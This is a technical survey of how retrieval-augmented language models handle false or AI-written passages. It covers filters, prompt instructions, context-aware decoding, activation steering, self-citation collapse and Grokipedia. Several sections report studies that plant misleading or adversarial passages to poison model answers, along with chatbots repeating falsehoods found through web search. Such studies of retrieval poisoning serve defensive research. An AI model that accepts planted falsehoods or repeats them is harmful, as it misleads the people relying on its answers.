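Zeng and colleagues then used both kinds of judgement as filters. They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions that Mistral could nearly always answer unaided and planted misleading passages about them in the collection. Mistral's accuracy fell to 29.0 per cent. Filters that asked the model for its judgement left accuracy at about 30 per cent, while a filter that used the model's activations raised it to 72.5 per cent. On other questions, with no planted passages, the activation filter raised accuracy from 24.4 to 32.4 per cent, and asking the model brought no improvement.

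Without any passages, Mistral would have scored 97.2 per cent on the 1,000 questions, so the filter undid only part of the harm the passages caused. These questions also favoured the filter, because a passage that contradicts a correct memory is usually false. If the memory is wrong or out of date, the same filter would remove a passage that corrects it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the activations can't show whether a passage is true when the model lacks the knowledge, and that a system would probably need outside sources for that.

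### A passage can be sufficient and false

Asking a model to judge the supporting text works much better with a stronger model and a more exact question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether the text as a whole contains enough information to give a definite answer. They count text as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, whether or not that answer is right.

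This makes sufficiency different from both relevance and factuality. The passage about the diesel engine at Port Ellery is highly relevant to a question about the date of the lamp, but insufficient. The false 1924 passage is sufficient by itself, but adding the 1931 passage makes the text insufficient, because the two contradict each other and nothing shows which is correct.

In 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. It was given one worked example and did not see the right answers. It then judged the text insufficient for 55.4 per cent of the questions in Musique, even though that text comes with the dataset.

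Discarding all insufficient text would be a mistake, because the stronger models tested by Joren and colleagues still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions whose answers a model could guess. In others, the text supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest, or it showed which meaning of an ambiguous question to choose.

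Models also declined to answer less often when they were given supporting text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without text and 52 per cent with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Joren and colleagues therefore used the sufficiency label to decide when to withhold an answer, without changing the text. They trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the label and the answering model's stated confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent, but it didn't help Gemma, a smaller Google model, on Musique.

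### Useful text that filters remove

Every filter sometimes deletes the evidence. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Context Filtering with Reward Modeling in Question Answering*, measured how often theirs did. They trained a model to summarise passages that contained the answer in one sentence each. On Natural Questions, 76 per cent of the summaries kept the answer word for word. The reader's EM fell from 59.6 to 55.2 when it was given the summaries, which had a fifth of the tokens. EM fell less than the share of lost answers would suggest, perhaps because the reader would have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

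Filters that only delete sentences can lose less than filters that also rewrite the rest. *Provence* (2025) describes a model that ranks and prunes passages in one pass. In one setting, it removed half the passage text for a set of biomedical questions, and the score went from 80.7 to 80.6. For questions about course syllabuses, it removed 61 per cent of the text, and the score fell from 52.9 to 49.8. Developers would need to test such a filter on a new kind of document before relying on it.

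Judging each passage separately can also remove evidence that matters only in combination. In the medical tests in *HYPER*, two filtering methods shortened the text but were about as accurate as plain retrieval on average, probably because a diagnosis can rest on several weak clues that each look unnecessary alone.

Some filters include safeguards against losing useful evidence, but some of these safeguards let bad text through. *NeocorRAG* (2026) describes a filter that always keeps the highest-ranked documents and prunes only the rest. When those top documents lack the answer, they distract readers more than lower-ranked ones do. In one method from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), a model lists the documents worth keeping, and if it lists none, the reader gets all of them. The filter therefore removes nothing when every document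 is bad, much as Knowledge Card's truth filter always passes something. Corrective RAG, which the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) covers, searches the web instead when the retrieved evidence looks poor. The method in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) stores what it discards so that a later step can recover it.

A filter may also remove little from the prompt and still make an answer worse. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a test on 75 questions about long chat histories. The researchers used 651 labelled answers to set and check a cut-off score for passages. The cut-off rejected 96 of 1,192 candidates, but the prompts had room for fewer than 300, and nearly all the rejected passages would have been left out anyway. Only one prompt changed. It lost a passage that the labels marked as unhelpful,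 and the reader's answer changed from the correct "two months" to "three months".

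## Instructions and decoding rules that tell the reader which source to trust

No filter removes every false passage, so the reader often has to choose between the supplied text and its own knowledge. Developers can influence this choice with an instruction in the prompt, a decoding rule that adjusts next-word probabilities, or a change to the model's internal activations. Each method can help or harm, depending on whether it favours the correct source.

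### Answering only from the supplied text

A common instruction to the reader is to use only the retrieved passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this instruction on a system small enough to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The reader was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. For each question, it received three passages drawn from a collection of about 19,600 FEVER evidence sentences and ten fuller passages that Fasolino wrote. If the passages lacked the answer, it had to reply "Not enough information".

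| Text supplied | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| None | 83.7 | 0 |
| True passages on other topics | 0 | 100 |

Each row covers 147 runs, but the test had only 37 different questions. The reader was about six points more accurate without text. Fasolino acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because the runs without text needed a different instruction, which told the reader to answer from its own knowledge. Most of the loss came from questions where the search failed to find the right text. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the reader named the San Francisco 49ers without text and replied "Not enough information" with it.

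The reader declined all 147 times because it followed the instruction, not because the off-topic passages confused it. It could have answered most of the questions. Following the instruction also leaves it exposed to false text. When Fasolino altered facts in the retrieved passages, the reader answered fewer questions correctly as more passages were altered. It also declined more often, but in many answers it repeated a false detail while saying that the text was insufficient, so a refusal doesn't show that the reader detected an error.

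The instruction does almost no harm when the text contains the answer. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a similar prompt with ordinary passages. The models averaged 74.6 with the prompt and 74.7 without it.

Newer commercial models follow instructions about which source to trust just as closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on PopQA questions with one false sentence placed before each. The models gave the false answer nearly every time when told to use only the document, and between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. PopQA includes obscure subjects, so some models may have had no answer of their own.

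### How FutureBench compares instructions

An instruction to trust the model's own knowledge should protect it from false text, but it could also make the model reject true news. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested both effects. They built the benchmark from TiEBe, a collection of dated questions about notable events, and treated each question in the same way:

1. Gemini 3 Flash writes three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the right answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open.
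2. The tested model answers without a passage, which shows whether it already knows the answer.
3. The model answers again with each passage, under several different instructions.
4. Gemini labels each response as correct, false in the planted way, wrong in some other way, or a refusal.

The benchmark has 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs and 1,802 about later events. Researchers can renew it by running the old questions on newer models, whose training data include the recent events, and by adding questions about newer events. Lai and Huang advise reporting the two sets separately, since new questions may be harder or easier. No person checked the labels, but GPT-5.1 agreed with 92 per cent of a sample of 200.

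Four of the instructions matter most here:

- **Baseline** tells the model to use both sources and, if they disagree, give the answer it believes.
- **Verify** tells it to check that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage.
- **Adversarial-Aware** warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and gives the model's own knowledge priority.
- **Knowledge-Anchor** tells the model to settle on its own answer first, compare it with the passage, and keep it if the two conflict.

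Lai and Huang designed the last two to reduce the harm from false passages. When the model has no knowledge of its own, both let it use the passage cautiously.

The table shows results for events before the cutoff. The figures for false passages are the share of questions on which the model gave the planted answer, and those for true passages are accuracy. The Adversarial-Aware figures combine the published results for questions each model could already answer and those it couldn't.

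| Model | False passage, Baseline | False passage, Verify | False passage, Adversarial-Aware | True passage, Baseline | True passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22.0 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

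Asking for a check made every model do worse with both kinds of passage. One question was whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Given a passage that named Julian Castro, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

Verify's weakness is that it also tells the model to rely mainly on the passage. On 902 later questions, an instruction that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised the share of false answers in all five models tested. Replacing that instruction with Verify lowered the share from 96.7 to 79.2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 97.3 to 95.6 per cent for o4-mini. The prompts also differed in wording, so these figures only roughly separate the effect of the check from that of the priority rule.

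Adversarial-Aware reduced false answers in every model and kept accuracy with true passages within a point of Baseline. It also restored 546 of the 552 correct GPT-5.1 answers that Verify had changed to the planted ones.

### The cost for true news

Those results cover events that the models could have learned about in training. For events after the cutoff, the models knew at most 10 per cent of the answers, and under Baseline they accepted 72 to 94 per cent of the false answers. For these later events, Lai and Huang tested the two protective instructions only on o4-mini.

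| Instruction | False answers with a false passage (%) | Change in accuracy with a true passage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3 | – |
| Verify | 95.6 | −2.5 |
| Knowledge-Anchor | 84.1 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Adversarial-Aware | 75.2 | −2.5 |

The Adversarial-Aware instruction prevented false answers on 7.1 per cent of questions and lost correct answers on 2.5 per cent. If preventing a false answer matters as much as losing a correct one, the instruction helps overall when more than about a quarter of the passages are false (2.5 / (7.1 + 2.5) = 0.26). Below that share, Baseline is better for news. Even with the warning, o4-mini repeated three quarters of the false answers, presumably because it had nothing to compare them with.

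The test may understate the harm for facts that change. Unlike most questions about dated events, a question about who holds an office has an older answer that the model may have learned. A model that favours its own knowledge could then reject a correct passage and name the previous office-holder.

General suspicion can lower accuracy by much more than 2.5 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verify reduced false answers about later events from 71.6 to 60.9 per cent, but also reduced accuracy with true passages from 71.6 to 56.0 per cent, mostly because the model declined to answer.

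### Context-aware decoding

The effect of an instruction depends on how each model interprets it, whereas a decoding rule acts directly on the probabilities from which the model chooses each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) for models that ignore the text they are given. Their example is LLaMA, which answered that Argentina had won two World Cups although the supplied document listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

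At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token *y* twice, without the text (p₀) and with it (p₁). CAD then favours tokens that the text has made more likely:

p_CAD(*y*) ∝ p₁(*y*) × [p₁(*y*) / p₀(*y*)]^*α*

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one. Setting *α* = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger *α* gives the text more influence. Shi and colleagues used *α* = 1 for questions where the text conflicts with the model's memory.

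Suppose the reader knows that the Port Ellery lamp dates from 1931 but receives the false passage that gives 1924. The probabilities are invented, and each year counts as one token.

| | 1931 (right) | 1924 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Without text, p₀ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With the false passage, p₁ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| p₁ × (p₁ / p₀) | 0.057 | 2.133 |
| After rescaling | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The passage had already misled the reader, and CAD raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.80 to 0.97. CAD can also create an error. If the reader began with a probability of 0.80 for 1931 and the passage lowered it only to 0.55, ordinary decoding would still favour 1931, but CAD would give the wrong answer, 1924, a probability of 0.73.

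Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions in which a random name replaces the right answer in each passage. The score counts the inserted name as correct. CAD raised LLaMA 30B's exact match from 9.6 to 37.7, so the model followed the text far more often, which would be a failure if the aim were to give the true answer.

### Why no fixed weight suits both cases

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that CAD and several later rules all fit one formula:

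*q*(*y*) ∝ p₀(*y*)^(1−*τ*) × p₁(*y*)^*τ*

The weight *τ* sets how much the text influences the reader. At *τ* = 0 the reader ignores the text, at *τ* = 1 it reads normally, and CAD with *α* = 1 corresponds to *τ* = 2. In the first Port Ellery example, the reader gives 1931 only if *τ* is below 0.38. With the same probabilities, if the passage were right and the reader's memory wrong, the reader would need a *τ* above 0.38 to answer correctly. A fixed weight therefore fails in one of the two cases.

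Jiang and colleagues gave four open models passages altered to contradict facts that each model knew. Exact match with the correct answers was between 1.0 and 5.3 with ordinary decoding and below 1 with context-aware decoding (CAD). The false passages caused most of the loss in accuracy, and CAD removed most of the little accuracy that remained.

The paper's own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, raised the score to between 16 and 33. At each token, it compares the model's highest probability with and without the text. It sets *τ* above 1 if the text makes the model more certain, and at or below 1 otherwise. When the text was right and the model's memory was wrong, the method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.5 to 75.0 but lowered the other three models' scores by 2 to 4 points.

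This rule can choose either source without anyone knowing beforehand which is right, but it relies on the model's confidence. The passage about the invented president "Oliver Trump" gave a model higher confidence in a falsehood than it had previously had in the truth. In such a case, the rule would give the false text more influence.

### Measuring the conflict first

CAD can also worsen answers when the text and the model's memory agree. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports that CAD lowered performance by about 24 per cent on questions without a conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that strong amplification can make a model stop too early or too late. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then kept copying the passage. AdaCAD reduces the damage by setting *α* according to how much the text changes the probabilities.

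Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, predict whether there is a conflict before choosing a rule. For each attention head, they measure how the model divides its attention between the supplied text and its own output. A small trained classifier uses these scores to predict a conflict. If it predicts none, the model decodes normally. Otherwise it uses CAD with an adjusted strength:

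*α*_adj = *α* / (1 + *λs*)

Here *s* is the average attention score, between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets its weight. With the published settings of *α* = 1 and *λ* = 1, the strength can vary only between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and colleagues intend *s* to be high when the model relies on the text, so that the adjustment is weaker. But their printed formula makes *s* high when the model attends to its own output, which would reverse the effect. This may be a misprint.

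These are the accuracy figures for Llama 3 8B on one ordinary question set and on NQ-Swap, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Decoding rule | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6 | 47.2 |
| CAD | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| AdaCAD | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 88.0 | 65.3 |

The method kept nearly all the accuracy that CAD lost on TriviaQA and followed the altered text more often on NQ-Swap. In a separate test with Llama 2 7B, the full method scored 81.1, compared with 78.6 when it applied the adjusted rule to every question, so predicting conflicts added 2.5 points. The method takes about twice as long as CAD (0.96 seconds per question against 0.50).

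It is meant to settle every conflict in favour of the text, so detecting the disagreement over Port Ellery would make the reader more likely to answer 1924.

The method in *Accept or Repair* has the same limitation, although it avoids CAD's side effects more simply. It keeps the model's ordinary answer if that answer appears in the passage, and tries contrastive decoding only if it doesn't. A false answer copied from the passage would therefore pass the check. The method raised scores by 12.5 points on passages with altered answers and by 2.3 on ordinary ones, while CAD raised the first score by 7.8 and lowered the second by 2.1.

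*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a rule for handling conflicts between retrieved documents. The rule weights each document by whether it seems sufficient and how confidently the model predicts the next token from it. The 1924 passage could score well on both.

### Steering activations towards one source

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, shift the model's preference inside the network, and they can shift it either way. They started with questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after a false passage, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. They then chose the layer at which the average activations with and without the passage pointed in the most different directions. The steering direction *v* is the average without the passage minus the average with it.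 To steer the model, they add a multiple of *v* to its activation *h* at that layer:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

This *α* is unrelated to the one in CAD. A positive value steers the model towards its own knowledge, and a negative value steers it towards the text. The table shows how often four models gave each source's answer on NQ-Swap, before and after steering towards that source.

| Model | Own answer (%) | Text's answer (%) |
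|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

Steering lowers accuracy when no passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge. On questions the model had answered perfectly without a conflicting passage, accuracy fell to between 81 and 98 per cent with steering towards its own knowledge, and between 86 and 92 per cent with steering towards the text.

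A direction learned from short factual conflicts also changed how models used retrieved documents. Steering towards the text raised Llama's score from 62 to 82 on RGB, where the documents are deliberately false and models score higher by following them. On CRAG, which has real, often noisy search results, the four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Steering gives developers finer control than an instruction, but someone still has to choose the direction. It also requires access to the model's activations.

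### When nobody knows which source is right

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no amount of tuning can make a fixed preference work everywhere. They score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0, and multiply the average by 100. If *π* is the share of supplied texts that are right, a fixed rule's score is:

score = *π* × (score with right text) + (1 − *π*) × (score with wrong text)

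This is a straight line when plotted against *π*. In their tests with Qwen3.5-35B, text-following methods scored between 64 and 72 with right text and between −57 and −74 with wrong text. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own passage, avoided such large losses but scored only 40 with right text. The model without any text scored about −1. A text-following reader that scored 70 with right text and −60 with wrong text would beat the model without text only when more than about 45 per cent of the texts were right.

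The size of a disagreement doesn't show which source to trust, because it is the same whichever one is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B wrong text and recording the amplification strength that AdaCAD set. It averaged 0.375 when the model could answer the question unaided and 0.367 when it couldn't. On 267 questions that the model could answer unaided, wrong text led to a wrong answer 19.9 per cent of the time with ordinary reading, 47.9 per cent with CAD and 69.7 per cent with AdaCAD. All three gave the right answer 11 to 13 per cent of the time, so the amplification mainly turned refusals into errors.

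Choosing well requires an estimate of how often the text is right in such conflicts, together with evidence about the particular fact:

odds that the text is right = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the passage gives 1924 for Port Ellery, the reader recalls 1931, and one of them is right. Suppose also that the reader's recall is so consistent that this level of consistency is three times as likely when its memory is right as when it is wrong. If passages are right in 80 per cent of such conflicts, the odds that this one is right are 4 × 1/3, a probability of 57 per cent, and the system answers 1924. If passages are right in only 60 per cent, the odds are 1.5 × 1/3, a probability of 33 per cent, and the system answers 1931.

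Pham Van and Tran built a system on this principle. The model writes notes from memory in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how likely each statement is to be true, partly from how often it recurs. Another component combines these estimates with *π* and answers only if one candidate has a probability above one half. When Qwen was given wrong text on questions it could answer unaided, adding the notes raised its share of correct answers from 8.2 to 67.0 per cent. The full system scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best rival method.

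In the main comparison, the researchers set *π* to the true share of correct texts. An operator would have to estimate this share, for example by checking a sample of past questions, and it could differ between topics or change over time. The gains also disappeared on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, which most need supplied text.

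## AI-written web pages returned by search

Several methods described so far depend on knowing where a passage came from. Astute RAG labels the model's own passage, and COMBO assumes that retrieved text is factual. But a model may have written a web page that search returns, and often nothing on the page indicates that it did.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Port Ellery lighthouse, gets the wrong date of 1924, and publishes the answer on a travel site. Another system that later searches for the lighthouse may retrieve that page and treat it as an ordinary passage. The page would then bypass any check reserved for generated text, even though readers in paired tests often preferred generated passages even when the passages were wrong.

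### A model that retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens as such pages accumulate. Each run began with one question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) had cited for it. A model answered the question ten times from those pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. The articles became sources for the next round in one of three ways:

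- **Replace All:** new articles replace every source in each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One:** one article replaces one original page in each round, for up to 20 rounds.
- **Search:** articles join the original pages in a growing pool, and a retriever picks the ten most relevant pieces of text, for up to 30 rounds.

The 1,019 questions asked either for a comparison, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, or for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. A comparison question counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same people or things, and an advice question did if GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases.

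Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. These are some of the results:

| Simulation and model | Type of question | Runs | Collapsed in round 1 (%) | Collapsed at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | comparison | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | comparison | 101 | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | comparison | 60 | 3.3 | 80.0 |
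| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | comparison | 60 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | comparison | 742 | 7.0 | 73.9 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | advice | 102 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

In one of the large Search experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22 to 89 per cent. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding self-written pages. The answers then varied only as much as random sampling would produce, and no collapse occurred.

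Which answer survives depends partly on chance. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers. On a question about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start but had dropped out by the tenth round. Agreement between repeated answers after a collapse is therefore not evidence that they are reliable.

### The effect of a single page

Collapse often began with the first self-written page. In the Replace One simulation, 22.8 per cent of comparison questions had collapsed after one such page replaced an original, compared with 28.7 per cent after articles had replaced every source.

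The model also cited its own pages much more often than the others. It cited 38.9 per cent of the self-written pages available to it, 9.4 per cent of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4 per cent of those classed as human-written. Pages containing the model's own answer to the same question therefore had unusual influence, while AI authorship in general made little difference.

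Druck and Smith tested whether the model cited self-written pages more often because they were better. They had GPT-5.2 score each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, then compared only pages with full marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly. The model cited 38.2 per cent of the 75 self-written pages in this group and 13.3 per cent of the 118 originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-written pages were about 26 percentage points more likely to be cited.

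Druck and Smith suggest that the model is biased towards its own writing. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote each article from the same pages the article was then added to, so the article summarised those pages and could support almost any sentence in the new answer. A score capped at 5 may also fail to separate a page that fits the question well from one written specifically for it. Testing articles by a different model, or articles that give a different answer, would help to settle this, and Druck and Smith list both as future work.

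Any real collapse would probably be slower than the simulated ones, because the simulations add no new human-written pages and two of the three guarantee that the model receives its own article. Both researchers work at Graphite, a marketing company, and most of their questions are the kind of comparison that marketers try to influence.

The experiments also excluded factual questions with one right answer, since answers to those should already agree. They therefore measured loss of variety, not whether the answers were correct, and do not show whether one self-written page would change a reader's answer about Port Ellery from 1931 to 1924.

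### Accuracy with polished and adversarial pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, did measure accuracy. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, in two versions:

- **Polished pages** combined several of the original results into an article optimised for search engines.
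- **Adversarial pages** did not use the original results. The model wrote an engaging draft, then replaced facts in it with plausible but wrong ones.

The researchers added one page per round until AI-written pages made up two thirds of the pool. In each round, either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano answered from the top ten. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers. The table shows the results after 20 rounds, with first-round accuracy for comparison.

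| Added pages and ranking method | AI-written share of top ten (%) | AI-written share of citations (%) | Accuracy at the start (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, BM25 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 |
| Polished, GPT-5-nano | 80.0 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Adversarial, BM25 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, GPT-5-nano | 0.1 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

Polished pages took about 80 per cent of the top ten places, compared with the 67 per cent expected from a random ranking. Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the shift. Yu, Kim and Kim call this a collapse in source diversity, though they measured it only by the share of AI-written pages and not by how similar the pages or answers were. The description is still reasonable, because the 20 polished pages drew on the same ten originals and so added little independent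 evidence.

The 19 per cent is the share of the top ten results that came from the adversarial pool, about two pages, not the share of all adversarial pages that BM25 returned. BM25 ranked most adversarial pages too low to appear, and the answering model almost never cited those that did. Accuracy with BM25 fell by 2.6 points, a small change for this test. Accuracy varied between 66.6 and 69.0 per cent across the reported rounds even when GPT-5-nano ranked the pages and almost no adversarial pages reached the top ten.

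GPT-5-nano's near-perfect score as a ranker may overstate its ability to detect false claims. The adversarial pages differed from the polished ones in more than their facts, because the model that wrote them did not have the original results or the search keywords taken from them. GPT-5-nano may have ranked these pages lower because they matched the question less closely. A harder test would change one decisive fact in a polished page and leave the rest unchanged. Ranking with a language model also costs much more than BM25, which is a problem for a large search engine.

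### How often chatbots cite AI-written pages

Public chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their public websites. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited, and the detector Pangram classed about 16 per cent of those 19,154 as AI-written. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

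Druck and Smith found a much higher share for ChatGPT, at 38.9 per cent in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. In June, the share was 45.8 per cent for comparison questions, which bring up commercial pages, and 27.5 per cent for advice questions. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted text it labelled as mixed. Neither figure measures the rate for chatbot use in general.

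### Grokipedia as a source

The best-documented AI-written source is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Its articles come from xAI's language model, Grok. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, counted citations in its database of AI prompts and responses. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic, so relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was far more prominent in chatbot citations than in search traffic.

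Those totals don't show how often a user would come across Grokipedia. Other Ahrefs figures, which Storyboard18 took from a report in The Verge, give a rough rate for ChatGPT. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of its responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9 per cent.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined Grokipedia's articles about himself. He found 32 errors in one 5,600-word article labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented. Wikipedia's article had 700 words and no errors. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, giving the journalist 19 years in the minor leagues. A model using that page might still answer some questions about the baseball player correctly, but could get questions about the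 journalist badly wrong.

One person's articles can't give an error rate for all of Grokipedia, but broader studies point to weak sourcing. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of Grokipedia closely follows Wikipedia but cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. PolitiFact reviewed a sample in November 2025 and found that text departing from Wikipedia often lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading claims. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared 1,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic and news sources than Wikipedia. They classified the types of source but did not test the articles' accuracy.

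Because so much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia, agreement between the two is weak evidence, and an error corrected in one may remain in the other. Lawfare reports that Grokipedia's review of suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026, with more than 13,000 suggestions waiting. According to Adair, updates resumed only in late September.

### Answers about false claims online

Citing an AI-written page doesn't by itself make an answer wrong, so the answers also need testing. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about known falsehoods. The Decoder reports that the share of responses repeating a falsehood rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, after the chatbots gained web search, while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. The drop in refusals doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share of false information among questions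 the chatbots did answer also rose, from about 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a newer test, in which NPR and NewsGuard based questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse.

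Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published further tests in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. The error rate is unknown because they do not give the total number of questions.

Most of the errors concerned images and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real. In the case most relevant here, a Gemini model correctly denied one story about the royal family, but then made false claims about King Charles intervening in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact doesn't report whether a model wrote those articles.

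The reporters asked the questions again after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window now answered correctly. On other questions, some models repeated their errors, and Grok replaced one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another, that he wasn't the mayor. So a reliable page can correct a wrong answer once search can find it, but it doesn't always.

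OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer connections, which differ from the consumer chatbots. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI noted that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

### Detectors of AI text

A detector could flag AI-written pages before the reader sees them, but its accuracy depends heavily on the text. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, and both classified every text correctly. They then tested both detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Pangram missed 31.4 per cent of these and GPTZero about 30 per cent, and the two disagreed on 19 articles. If people had written some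 of the articles, the real miss rates would be lower.

Pangram flagged 16 per cent of the pages cited by chatbots as AI-written. If it misses 31 per cent of AI-written pages and never flags a human-written one, the true share is about 23 per cent (0.16 / 0.686). A filter that removed every flagged page would then leave about 7 AI-written pages out of every 100 originally cited. Those pages matter because a single self-written page could start a collapse in the simulations.

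Druck and Smith point out that deliberate editing easily fools AI-text detectors, as does text from models new to them. A detector also wouldn't flag an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list of the best films, though its substance came from the model. Checking whether the model itself wrote a page, by comparing the page with the model's own answer, would be closer to the problem they describe, but they expect it to be harder.

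### Why generated does not mean false

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a page, not whether the page is correct. In the tests by Yu, Kim and Kim, the judge marked 66.8 per cent of the polished AI pages and 51.7 per cent of the original Google results as correct. The polished pages probably did better because each combined several results and so was more likely to include the answer. Of the adversarial pages, 38.4 per cent were still correct.

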